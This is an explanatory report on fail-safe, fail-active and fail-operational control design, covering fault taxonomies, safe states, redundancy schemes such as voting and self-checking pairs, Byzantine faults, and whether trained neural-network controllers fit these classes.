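# Fail-safe, fail-active and fail-operational design, and whether learned controllers fit these classes

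## Faults, failures and safe states

Fail-safe, fail-active and fail-operational design differ in what a control system should do after something in it goes wrong. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a safe condition, a fail-active system stays powered and acts to contain the danger, and a fail-operational system keeps performing its function. Engineers use these terms for burners, railway signals, aircraft and cars. In most of that equipment, a fault means a worn-out part or a programming mistake. Some newer controllers are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of programming by hand, and it is not obvious that the terms apply to them.

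### The control loop

A control system forms a loop. A sensor measures a physical process, a controller computes a command, and an actuator carries it out. This changes the process, which alters what the sensor measures next.

In a gas heating boiler, a flame detector produces an electrical signal while the gas burns. The controller reads this signal and the water temperature, and opens or closes the gas valve. The controlled process is the burning gas and the water it heats. If the flame goes out while the valve stays open, unburnt gas fills the chamber and the next spark can set off an explosion, so the controller's most important function is to shut the valve when the flame goes out.

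*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of teaching slides on a hazard analysis method, divides the controller into two parts. The process model is the controller's current picture of the process, built from feedback and other information. The control algorithm selects an action based on that model. In a simple burner control, the process model may be a single stored value, flame present or flame absent, and the algorithm a single rule, to close the valve if the flame is absent. Either part can cause trouble on its own. For example, a correct rule can issue a dangerous command if the process model is wrong.

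A physical process, such as a chemical reaction or gas flowing through an open valve, continues after its controlling computer stops. Engineers therefore sample a process much faster than it changes. One rule of thumb is to keep the interval between measurements below a tenth of the time the process takes to respond to a sudden change in its input. A check on the controller has to run at a similar pace, or it will detect the problem only after the damage has occurred.

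### From fault to harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines "fault", "error" and "failure", which are nearly synonymous in everyday speech, as links in a causal chain. A fault is the cause of an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service.

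The definitions in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, fit this chain well enough. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) quotes the standard's definitions of a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, and a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour because a fault has shown itself. The abnormal condition can lie in the hardware, the software or the specification, which states what the system is supposed to do.

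Suppose the memory cell holding the burner's "flame present" value gets stuck at "present". This is a fault, but the stored value is still right while the flame burns, so Avižienis and colleagues call the fault dormant. Then a draught blows the flame out. The stored value is now wrong, so the fault has become active and produced an error. The burner control fails when the program reads this value and leaves the valve open. Gas then collects in the chamber, and harm follows if something ignites it while people are near.

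The chain can break at several points. The program may overwrite a bad value before using it, or a spare component may supply the correct one, and many errors never affect the system's output. The chain also repeats at each level, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. The stuck memory cell is a failure to the chip maker but a fault to the designer of the burner control, so anyone who uses these words has to say which system they mean.

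The last step, from failure to harm, passes through a hazard. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", where harm means injury or damage to people's health. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, finds this wording loose and suggests a more usable definition, in which a hazard is a state or event that already contains most of the causes of an accident and needs only one or two more. A chamber full of unburnt gas is an example. The time available for a safety response is the time until the remaining cause occurs.

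### Random and systematic faults

The stuck memory cell came from physical decay. In IEC 61508 the failures that result from such decay are random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular part will go, but large numbers of similar parts fail at a fairly steady rate, and manufacturers can measure it. If a component fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it still works after t hours is

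R(t) = e^(−λt)

and its mean time to failure is 1/λ. Reliability engineers often count in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A part rated at 100 FIT has λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over ten years of continuous service, or 87,600 hours, its chance of failing is 1 − e^(−0.00876), a little under 0.9 percent. A company with 100,000 such burners in the field should expect to lose the part in roughly 870 of them, and can decide in advance whether that is acceptable.

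The company has no such figure for a systematic fault. Ladkin (2018) quotes the IEC 61508 definition in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. A systematic failure is related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors can eliminate it. The usual causes are human errors in the safety requirements, the hardware design or the software.

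Suppose the burner's programmer overlooked a case, so the program skips the flame check whenever the thermostat calls for heat at the instant the flame goes out. Every unit has this fault when it leaves the factory, before any part has worn out, so replacing a controller with a new one of the same model doesn't remove the fault.

The faults behind systematic failures are often very hard to find in large programs, even though an engineer can in principle reproduce such a failure at will by recreating its cause. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the design faults left in large, complex software are elusive because they become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and external requests. These combinations seldom occur, and testers struggle to reproduce them.

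The two kinds of failure differ in predictability because they are triggered differently. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, includes a note from the technical report ISO/TR 12489 stating that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when the conditions for it are met. How often the burner's software fails in service therefore depends on how often the trigger occurs, which varies with the house. A different thermostat could multiply the number of failures by a hundred without any change to the burner control. A failure rate calculated from a long field trial would describe only the houses in the trial and would not carry over to a different setting. Similarly, according to the notes in IEC 61508, accurate statistics on systematic failures are hard to obtain because the events that lead to them cannot easily be predicted.

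Ladkin warns that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what statisticians mean by the word. Every other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic, so that category includes causes as different as typing errors and requirements that nobody thought to write down.

When requirements are missing from its specification, a system can comply with the specification fully and still do something its users find unacceptable. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, and attribute it to a fault in the specification. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one.

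### What makes a state safe

The burner is safe when it is off. With the valve shut, no gas enters the chamber, and the worst result is usually a cold house. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable" implies a threshold that somebody has to set, and some risk remains below it.

A safe state is a condition of the equipment or process that a computer controls, not a condition of the computer itself, such as "shut down" or "reset". IEC 61511-1, a standard for the process industries, defines it as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*. Whether it is safe for a computer to lose power therefore depends on the equipment its actuators operate. Burner designers commonly fit a valve that needs current to stay open and that a spring closes when the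 current stops. The burner is then safe when its controller loses power, but only because someone chose the valve with that in mind.

A car driven by a computer at 108 kilometres an hour, with nobody ready to take the wheel, covers 30 metres every second. If the computer switches itself off, the car keeps moving towards any bend or traffic ahead with no one steering. The car does have safe states, and being stopped well clear of traffic may be one, but something must steer and brake to reach them.

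A state that is safe for one component may be unsafe for the whole system. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system in which two electric motors share the work of turning the wheels. When one motor develops a fault, it stops applying torque, which is safe for that motor. Whether the car is safe depends on how much torque the other motor can supply. The same reasoning applies to the traffic around the car, since other road users may have to react when it pulls over to the side of the road.

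### A controller that nobody wrote

Suppose also that the car's controller is a learned policy, a mapping from observations to actions that developers obtain by training. The observations are camera images and the car's speed, and the actions are settings of the steering, brake and accelerator. The policy is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations containing a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary and the network drives very badly.

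Developers can train the network in two main ways. In imitation learning, they feed it recordings of human driving. A training program compares the network's output with what the human driver did and adjusts each weight slightly to shrink the difference, repeating this over a huge number of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator that awards points for progress and deducts them for collisions, and the training program adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Either way, developers can then freeze the weights and install a copy in every car.

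No one writes a rule about cyclists. If the car brakes for them, it is because the weights together turn most images of cyclists into a braking command. Each response depends on a great many weights, and a single weight can affect the response to a vast range of images, so an engineer who opens the file finds no entry for cyclists. Researchers can sometimes trace part of what a network computes, but they cannot yet translate a whole driving network into a list of rules for a reviewer to check against a specification. Nor can a reviewer separately inspect the two parts of Thomas's controller, the picture of the process and the rule for acting on it. A reviewer can read the burner control's rule, but the main way to check the policy is to run it on many inputs and observe the outputs.

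This policy might fail to brake for a cyclist carrying a ladder even though every chip works and the software performs exactly the arithmetic that the developers installed. Another car with the same weights would do the same thing given the same images, so in that respect the failure looks systematic. Yet no one can point to the faulty line, and the specification may not cover ladders. Engineers have a separate term, functional insufficiency, for shortfalls like this that cause harm although nothing has broken. Stolte and colleagues assume that faults are discrete and distinguishable. On that basis, an engineer can list the burner's faults, starting with the stuck memory cell, but it is much less clear what such a list would contain for a set of weights.

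### When nothing signals the fault

A system's response to a fault needs a trigger. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which the system detects and warns about, from unsignalled ones. The detector can also fail, by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning when the function has been lost. A common detector is the watchdog, a separate device that monitors the controller for a regular pulse and forces the process into a safe state if the pulse stops. It catches a program that has crashed, but not one that computes wrong answers on time, because that program keeps sending its pulse.

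Conventional software can contribute to an accident even when it works as designed. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, describes a Learjet 60 whose crew rejected a take-off at Columbia Metropolitan Airport in South Carolina on 19 September 2008. An exploding tyre had damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the computer's process model wrongly represented the aircraft as in flight. The computer ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead, and the accident destroyed the aircraft. Thomas cautions that many factors contributed, but his main point is that the control system operated exactly as its designers intended. The sensors had a physical fault, but a check of the software's behaviour against its design would have found nothing wrong.

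Leveson's *STPA Handbook* makes the more general point that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. The driving policy can get into trouble without even a damaged sensor. As the car approaches the cyclist with the ladder, the network keeps producing correctly formatted steering and brake commands on time, and every hardware self-test passes. The car may have an excellent procedure for stopping safely, but that procedure has no trigger if nothing signals the fault.

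## What fail-safe, fail-active and fail-operational mean

When something signals a fault, the system responds in a way its designers chose in advance. Texts on system safety often divide these responses into three classes: fail-passive, fail-active and fail-operational. A fail-passive system responds by removing energy or disengaging.

The air brakes on a train are fail-passive. Air pressure holds them off, so if the air line breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. A traffic signal that falls back to blinking red after a fault is fail-active. It no longer gives each road its turn, but it still warns drivers, and it needs power to do so. Three computers that receive the same inputs and vote on the output are fail-operational for a single failure, because the two working computers outvote the faulty one and the machine they control runs as before.

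"Fail-safe" is a broader term than "fail-passive". It covers any response in which a system stops performing its function and moves to a safe state, whether by removing energy or by other means. In the lecture notes *Practical Approach to Reliability, Safety, and Active Fault-tolerance* (2000), Izadi-Zamanabadi describes a fail-safe unit as reaching its predefined safe state "actively or passively".

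### How the words came into use

*Fail-safe Systems*, a topic page from the engineering society IEEE, traces fail-safe design to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century. A semaphore signal was an arm on a post that a signalman moved by cable. In a fail-safe signal, the arm went to "stop" if the cable broke. Railways also kept signals at "danger" when not in use, so somebody had to act before a train could pass. These defaults suit railways because a stopped train is usually safe.

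During the Cold War, nuclear bombers that had received an attack order had to wait at a "failsafe point" just outside Soviet airspace, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. The crews would not arm their bombs or fly on until a second order confirmed the first, so the bombs stayed unarmed if the radio failed.

Other fields use the same words differently. In computing, Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-passive" if its output sticks at one value when it fails. By that definition, a burner control whose valve command sticks at "open" is fail-passive, even though the boiler could explode. In aviation, an autopilot that fails passively leaves the aircraft controllable so that the pilot can take over.

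The terms are used no more consistently in automated driving. Stolte and colleagues list 22 publications on automated vehicles that use terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them or citing a definition. Among publications that do define the word, some require a faulty system to abandon normal operation but keep enough working to reach a safe state, while others require normal operation to continue. Schorn (2021), in a thesis on automated driving, takes the first view, that after a single failure certain systems must keep running long enough to hand control to a human driver or bring the car into a safe state. A steering system that works for thirty seconds after a fault might meet that requirement, but under the stricter definition it would have to steer for the rest of the journey. A carmaker and a supplier may therefore agree that a system should be "fail-operational" while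 expecting different behaviour after a fault.

### Passive and active safeguards

Leveson's lecture slides *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (2006) distinguish passive safeguards from active ones. A passive safeguard maintains safety by its presence and fails into a safe state. An active safeguard works only if something detects and corrects a hazardous condition.

Several of Leveson's passive examples come from places where rescue is difficult. In a bathyscaphe, a deep-diving vessel, magnets hold the ballast in place. If electrical power fails, the weights drop and the vessel rises to the surface. The early Apollo missions followed a path that would return the spacecraft to Earth if its engines failed to put it into lunar orbit. Neither arrangement needs a sensor to detect the failure or a computer to select a response.

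Passive safeguards rely on physical principles. Leveson considers them more dependable than detection and recovery equipment, but they restrict the designer more and are not always feasible. The same trade-off appears in electronic circuits. Microchip's *System Design Approach*, a guide from a chip manufacturer, gives the example of an optocoupler, which sends a signal as light across an insulating barrier. The voltage the barrier can withstand depends on its material and thickness, which stay constant over the part's life, so a dangerous breakdown is extremely unlikely under nominal conditions. But a complex hardware system is unlikely to consist entirely of such parts.

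Designers can also wire ordinary parts so that the most likely faults have harmless results. The electronics textbook All About Circuits describes an emergency alarm in which pressing a switch closes a circuit and sounds a siren. A broken wire disables the switch, and nobody finds out until an emergency. In the improved version, closed switches in series keep current flowing through a relay, which holds the siren off. Pressing any switch stops the current and sounds the siren. A broken wire does the same, so the fault causes a false alarm.

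The improved alarm is fail-safe for broken wires but unsafe for some short circuits. If damaged insulation lets two wires touch and bypass a switch, pressing that switch no longer interrupts the current and the siren stays silent.

Some hazards cannot be removed by cutting the power. A cooling-water valve can open when it loses current, whereas a boiler's gas valve should close, but opening helps only if the water flows without a pump. *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, an article by the consultancy Risknowlogy, lists safe actions that may need energy, such as activating a pump or injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that slows a reaction. When they do, a power cut can disable the protection.

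An active safeguard can therefore fail by doing nothing. A book chapter, *Procedural, Active, and Passive Safety*, discusses four emergency power units that failed to start when needed, three in hospitals and one in a chemical plant. Leveson concludes that a system with no passive route to a safe state needs ultra-reliable hazard detectors. A designer can add a device that tests the detector by periodically simulating the dangerous condition, and a second device that checks that the tests keep happening. These devices can fail too, and Leveson warns that the growing complexity makes the protection less likely to work when needed.

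The distinction between safeguards is related to the distinction between fault responses, but is not the same. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats while its control system is working correctly, and an emergency cooling pump starts. The pump is an active safeguard, but this is not a fail-active response. Now suppose the controller detects that its own temperature sensor has broken, so it stops the supply of chemicals and runs the cooling pump at full power until an operator arrives. This is a fail-active response because the fault is in the control system and the system keeps working to contain the hazard. Leveson's list of fallback states includes a close match called "hold", in which the system provides none of its functionality but takes steps to maintain safety or limit the damage.

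### Two meanings of fail-active

"Fail-active" has a second meaning that would exclude the reactor example. Stolte and colleagues report that some authors use it for a system that remains partly operational after a fault, and reserve "fail-operational" for one that remains fully operational. Usage of "fail-safe" also varies. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) calls one of its four categories of safety principles "safe fail". According to Stolte and colleagues, the paper uses that term for a system that behaves safely after a failure and "fail-safe" for one "designed not to fail", which is close to the reverse of common usage.

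In this second sense, a fail-active reactor would keep making its product at a lower rate, whereas in the powered sense it would stop production and keep itself cool. An engineer asked for "fail-active control" would have to check which the customer wants, since continued production requires the plant to keep handling hot chemicals with a broken sensor.

Knowledge (XXG) lists a third variant, "fail active operational", for highly redundant systems. Such a system tolerates the first failure of any part, then detects the second and turns itself off, which the same page calls "fail passive". The two labels here describe the same system after one failure and after two, and "active" adds no meaning to "operational".

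From here on, this report uses "fail-active" only in the powered sense, where the system stays powered after a covered fault and acts to keep the hazard contained until someone or something corrects the fault. Covered faults are the stated faults and combinations of faults for which a designer claims that a system belongs to a class. A system that keeps its function at reduced performance is fail-degraded.

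### Fail-silent, fail-stop and fail-degraded

"Fail-silent" and "fail-stop" usually describe a component's output. A fail-silent unit gives either correct output or none. A fail-stop unit also halts in a way that other units can detect, so they can distinguish a failed unit from one that has nothing to send. Izadi-Zamanabadi calls the opposite extreme uncontrolled failure, in which a unit may produce any value at any time.

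In the anti-lock brake computer Izadi-Zamanabadi describes, two synchronised processors do the same calculation, and comparators disconnect the output if the results differ. Two results are not enough to identify the faulty processor, so the anti-lock function stops. The driver can still brake, and the car is safer than it would be if the computer sent wrong commands.

A fail-silent response gives less protection when nobody is ready to take over. In a thesis on highly automated driving, Schmid (2021) notes that such a response does not bring the car into a safe state, because the driver no longer watches the traffic constantly.

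Stolte and colleagues leave "fail-silent" out of their classification because they found that other authors do not separate it sharply from "fail-safe", and because they doubt that a system can have no output at all. If a system normally sends commands continuously, a sudden stop also carries information. Zero volts on a steering line might mean that the computer has stopped, or it might be a command to point the wheels straight ahead. The receiving equipment has to tell which before it can respond safely.

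A "fail-degraded" system keeps providing its function safely after a fault but performs less well. For example, many combustion engines have a "limp home" mode that lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed. Some authors call this "fail-reduced", and others count it as fail-operational.

### A classification with four criteria

To remove these overlaps, Stolte and colleagues built a taxonomy that classifies what a system does in the presence of a particular combination of faults. Let F be the set of all distinct faults that can occur in the system, and let f be any subset of F. The subset may contain one fault or several, and it is empty when nothing is wrong. An engineer classifies the system's response to each f separately.

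The first criterion is whether a fault is present, that is, whether f contains anything. The second is whether the system can maintain a safe state in the presence of f. The third is whether it still provides its specified functionality, meaning the behaviour it is supposed to show towards its surroundings. The taxonomy combines the second and third criteria into one number, the operability o(f):

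o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified functionality

o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state and does not provide its specified functionality

o(f) = −1 otherwise

The value −1 covers two different situations. A car that has lost its steering at speed scores −1, and so does a car that follows its route perfectly with a broken obstacle detector. The second car still performs its function but is not in a safe state.

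The fourth criterion is performance, and it matters only when o(f) = 1. The available performance, p_a(f), is what the system can deliver with f present. The nominal performance, p_nom, is what its designers expect when it has no faults. Performance may be speed, torque, response time or several such quantities together.

| Class | Fault present? | Operability o(f) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
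| Operational | No | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | p_a < p_nom |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Not considered |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Not considered |

Each combination of faults leads to exactly one row. Fail-operational is stricter here than in Schorn's thesis, since a system that keeps going only until it can stop does not qualify. A fail-safe system also has to move to a well-defined condition. A machine that happens to stop somewhere harmless after a fault is not fail-safe for that reason alone, because nobody designed that outcome or can rely on it happening again.

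### Two motors on one steering rack

Stolte and colleagues apply the taxonomy to their steering system with two motors, A and B. Both motors push the same steering rack, a bar that moves left or right to turn the wheels. A computer calculates the torque needed and divides it between them. Stolte and colleagues assume the computer is fail-operational, so the example concerns only the motors.

As an invented example, suppose the car requires any torque between −10 and +10 newton metres, where the sign gives the direction, and motor B can cover the full range of steering angles on its own. Motor A develops a fault, f_A, and a protective mechanism forces it into a torque-free state. Motor A has given up its function in a defined way, so o_A(f_A) = 0 and it is fail-safe for this fault, provided that the steering remains safe without it.

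The class of the whole steering system depends on how much torque motor B can supply by itself. If B can supply −10 to +10 newton metres, the system still has its nominal performance and is fail-operational for f_A. If B can supply only −6 to +6, performance is below nominal, and the system is fail-degraded provided that this torque is enough to operate the car safely, perhaps at a lower speed. If B can supply only −1 to +1 and the car cannot follow the road, the operability of the steering is −1 and the system is fail-unsafe.

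Motor A does the same thing in all three cases, so an engineer cannot determine the steering system's class from the motor's data sheet. The example also shows why nominal performance is not the maximum. Two motors that each supply 10 newton metres can produce 20 together, but the car needs only 10, and the spare capacity allows the system to remain fail-operational.

Some motors have to be specifically designed to reach a torque-free state after a failure. Texas Instruments (2020) describes motors with two separately driven sets of coils around a single rotor. If one set fails, its circuit must fail safely so that it does not impede the rotor, which the other set continues to turn. A failed set that acted as a brake would use up some of the torque from the healthy set, and could reduce the steering from fail-operational to fail-degraded.

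A fail-safe system can also contain a fail-unsafe component. Stolte and colleagues' second example is an automated car with a separate emergency function called Safe Halt. During ordinary driving, the main software repeatedly plans an emergency path for Safe Halt. If a fault leaves the main software unable to keep the car safe, its operability is −1. Safe Halt then follows the emergency path to a stop while a separate detection system detects obstacles, and the operability of the whole driving system is 0. This works only if the component that switches between the main software and Safe Halt still functions. That component chooses based on the reported health of the other components.

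### Where fail-active belongs

The taxonomy has no row for fail-active systems, but they usually fall under fail-safe. For example, the reactor controller with the broken sensor has stopped production, its specified function, and maintains a safe state by running the cooling pump. Its operability is 0, the same as that of a train whose air brakes have come on. If the pump only slows the rise in temperature and the risk remains unreasonable, the operability is −1, even though the controller is still running the pump.

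The score does not show that the reactor's safe state needs continuing effort. If the electricity also fails, the train remains stopped and its operability is still 0, but the reactor loses its pump and its operability may fall to −1. A designer who chooses a fail-active response therefore needs to examine what happens if the first fault is followed by a loss of power, cooling water or anything else the response consumes. The taxonomy also has no variable for how long a safe state will last, even though the state may have to hold "until someone or something corrects the fault".

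A system's class can also depend on the wording of its function. If a traffic signal's specified function is to give each road its turn, the signal stops performing it when it blinks red, so it is fail-safe. If the function is to regulate a crossing, the signal is arguably fail-degraded, because blinking red still regulates the crossing, only less efficiently. Möller and Hansson's partly operational sense of "fail-active" avoids this difficulty because it corresponds directly to fail-degraded.

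### Which faults the claim covers

Since operability is a function of f, a system's class depends on which fault combinations are considered. The steering system with two strong motors is fail-operational for a fault in either motor alone, but fail-unsafe for faults in both, because nothing then turns the wheels. A buyer who is told that the steering is fail-operational therefore also needs to know which fault combinations that covers.

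Some engineering documents state which failures "fail-safe" covers. A design standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory defines the term as reaching and keeping a safe state after a loss of activation energy. It covers loss of electrical power, air supply or control signal, and expressly excludes internal failures in instruments. A valve that closes when its air supply fails can meet this definition even if a faulty instrument could hold it open. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly treats a nuclear plant component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation.

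A claim that a system is partly fail-safe can still be useful if the gaps are visible. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes a protection system that checks itself and has a second way of switching a machine off. It can tolerate some failures in the card that sends out commands, but not a failure in the card that receives the sensor signals, so the encyclopaedia calls it "not completely fail-safe".

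Designers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, because there are too many combinations of faults to test each one. A system with 100 distinct faults has 100 cases with one fault, 4,950 with two, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations in all, although a single argument can often cover a large group of them. A claim made under this assumption doesn't cover separate faults in both steering motors, but it does cover a broken power supply that feeds both, because that is one fault, even though it has the same effect on the car.

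Stolte and colleagues conclude that a claim about a whole system is invalid if it fails to cover even one combination of faults within the assumed number of simultaneous faults. Suppose engineers have shown that the steering survives 99 of the 100 possible single faults but have not analysed the last one. If that fault makes the computer command full left lock, the two healthy motors will both steer fully left. The steering is then not fail-operational, even though it survives the other 99 faults.

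A system-wide claim therefore requires knowing every relevant combination, which the paper calls "challenging to say the least". The paper also questions whether engineers can divide the faults of a real, complex system into discrete items. When the taxonomy was published, its basis was mainly theoretical, and it had not been validated in the series production of a safety-critical system.

The taxonomy also assumes that the specification is sufficient, that the designers have fully considered the limits of their technology, and that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state. Suppose the specification requires the steering to deliver 10 newton metres, but a wet, sloping bend requires 14. Both motors and the computer work perfectly, so an engineer who looks only for broken parts will take f to be empty and classify the steering as operational even though the car leaves the road.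 Avižienis and colleagues would count the missing requirement as a fault, but that changes the classification only if someone has listed it as a fault. Stolte and colleagues limit their taxonomy to faults as defined in ISO 26262 and leave functional insufficiencies, such as a driving policy that fails to brake for a cyclist carrying a ladder, to later work.

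## How redundant hardware detects and survives a fault

A broken part can trigger a safe response only if another part of the system detects it. The usual method is redundancy, in which the system has more units than its task requires and compares their outputs. An extra unit can reveal a fault or take over the work after one. The number of units needed depends on which of these functions the extra units must perform, and for how many faults.

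### A compared pair

The simplest arrangement is two units and a comparator that disconnects their output if their results differ, as in the anti-lock brake computer that Izadi-Zamanabadi describes. The pair is fail-silent for any fault that makes the results differ. The machine is fail-safe for that fault if losing the output leaves it in a safe state.

After the first fault, the pair disconnects its output and the function is lost. A second fault makes no difference as long as the output stays disconnected. The pair is safer than a single unit because it stops instead of sending wrong commands, but it is less reliable because a fault in either unit stops it. If each unit has a probability r of working throughout a mission, both work with probability r². For r = 0.99 this is 0.9801, so the pair loses its function about twice as often as a single unit would.

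Two healthy units can also disagree slightly if they read separate sensors, or read the same sensor a few milliseconds apart. A designer can set a tolerance for these differences, which leaves small errors undetected, or can make the units process identical data in step.

*Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) explains that computers' flight commands drift apart unless the computers use exactly the same data. The Shuttle's computers therefore synchronised before reading inputs and before sending outputs, and could then compare results bit by bit. NASA's *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements* describes a looser scheme that engineers considered first, in which each computer would have used its own sensors and the actuators would have evened out the small differences. The engineers dropped it because it depended on exact knowledge of a vehicle whose design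 was still changing.

### A standby unit

A designer can keep a function running after a fault by adding a spare unit. A monitor switches to the spare when it detects that the active unit has failed. There is no second result to compare, so the monitor usually relies on a self-test to detect the failure. Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, had two computers arranged this way. According to Sklaroff, switching to the spare took up to 2.75 seconds.

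The system is fail-operational for a fault in the active unit if the spare offers full performance and the process can tolerate the gap during switchover. With a simpler spare, it is fail-degraded. If the spare then develops a fault too, there is no other unit to switch to. The function stops if the monitor detects this second fault and disconnects the output. Otherwise, it continues with wrong commands.

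Redundant hardware relies on a monitor to detect faults. On earlier spacecraft, NASA had seen built-in test circuits fail and misreport the condition of the units they were testing. For the Shuttle, it preferred to compare operating data from units doing the same job in parallel. Its engineers also studied a standby scheme in which a separate device would detect dangerous structural loads and signal for a switch to the spare. They abandoned it, partly because the measurements that indicated danger varied during a mission.

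### Three units and a vote

A third unit makes it possible to identify which one is wrong. If three steering computers command 2, 2 and 9 newton metres, a voter passes the 2 to the motor and treats the third computer as faulty because it disagrees with the majority. The motor receives a correct command throughout, so the system is fail-operational for a fault in any one computer.

If the voter then excludes the faulty computer, the system can still compare the remaining two. A second fault makes them disagree, but voting cannot identify which one is faulty, so the system has to disconnect both or find the faulty one by self-test. If the voter keeps the first faulty computer in the vote and a second fails in the same way, the two will outvote the healthy one.

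The reliability of the arrangement follows from counting the cases in which at least two units work. All three work with probability r³. Exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three may be the one that fails. The sum is

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

For r = 0.99, this gives 2.940300 − 1.940598 = 0.999702, so voting reduces the chance of losing the function from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

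The benefit shrinks as the units age. At r = 0.5 the formula also gives 0.5, and below that three voting units are less reliable than one. A unit with a constant failure rate λ reaches r = 0.5 after 0.69/λ hours. Without repairs, the mean time to failure of the three-unit system is 5/(6λ), which is shorter than the 1/λ of a single unit. Voting suits missions that are short compared with the life of the parts, or equipment that technicians inspect and repair often.

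The formula assumes that the voter is perfect. If the voter works with probability 0.999, the result drops to 0.9987, and the voter causes most of the remaining failures. The formula also assumes that the units fail independently. Failure of a shared power supply can disable all three, and three copies of one learned policy will output the same wrong command if they receive the same images.

### Two self-checking pairs

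A designer with four units can arrange them as two compared pairs, A and B. Pair A controls the machine while its two units agree. If they disagree, pair A disconnects itself and pair B takes over. This resembles a standby arrangement, except that a disagreement between units triggers the switch instead of a failed self-test. The system doesn't need to identify which unit in pair A is faulty, because both are disconnected.

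The system is fail-operational for a fault in any one unit. Once a fault has disconnected pair A, a second fault in that pair has no further effect, but a second fault in pair B makes it disconnect too, so the function stops without sending a wrong command.

Each pair works with probability r², so at least one pair works with probability 1 − (1 − r²)², or about 0.9996 when r = 0.99. The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming independent units with r = 0.99 and perfect comparators, monitors, voters and switches.

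| Arrangement | Units | After a first fault | After a second fault | Chance of keeping the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared pair | 2 | Stops | Remains stopped | 0.9801 |
| Active unit and standby | 2 | Continues after a switchover | Loses the function | 0.9999 |
| Three units with voting | 3 | Continues without a gap | Stops, if the voter has excluded the first faulty unit | 0.9997 |
| Two self-checking pairs | 4 | Continues after a switchover | Stops if each pair has a fault, otherwise continues | 0.9996 |

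The standby arrangement has the highest figure and uses only two units, but it benefits most from assuming perfect monitoring. If the monitor detects only 90 percent of the active unit's failures, the figure falls to 0.9989, below the figures for four self-checking units and three voting units.

### Faults that send different data to different units

Voting works only if the healthy units start from the same information. A faulty sensor can prevent this by sending different values to different computers. For example, its output voltage may settle halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, so one computer reads 0 and another reads 1.

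Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. With oral messages, which a traitor can misreport when passing them on, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

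Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals cannot reliably agree on an order if one of them is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which of the other two is the traitor.

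If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack as ordered. But if the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal, and Lieutenant 2 has been ordered to retreat while Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. Lieutenant 2 follows the commander's order by the same rule, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each of them reports it to the other two, and each acts on the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

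In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so one traitor requires four generals and two traitors require seven. Six generals are too few for two traitors. If six were enough, three generals could each play two of the six parts, and one traitor among them would control only two parts. The three could then tolerate a traitor, which is impossible.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order without being caught. Ordinary majority voting also needs fewer units, since 2f + 1 are enough to outvote f faulty ones if all the healthy units have the same inputs.

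A Byzantine fault interrupted preparations for the launch of Shuttle mission STS-124 in 2008. NASA's *Test Stories* recounts that on 13 May, during fuel loading, one of the four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and during the investigation the last two disagreed with each other. All four computers were working correctly, and the fault was a cracked diode in a unit that relayed data to them.

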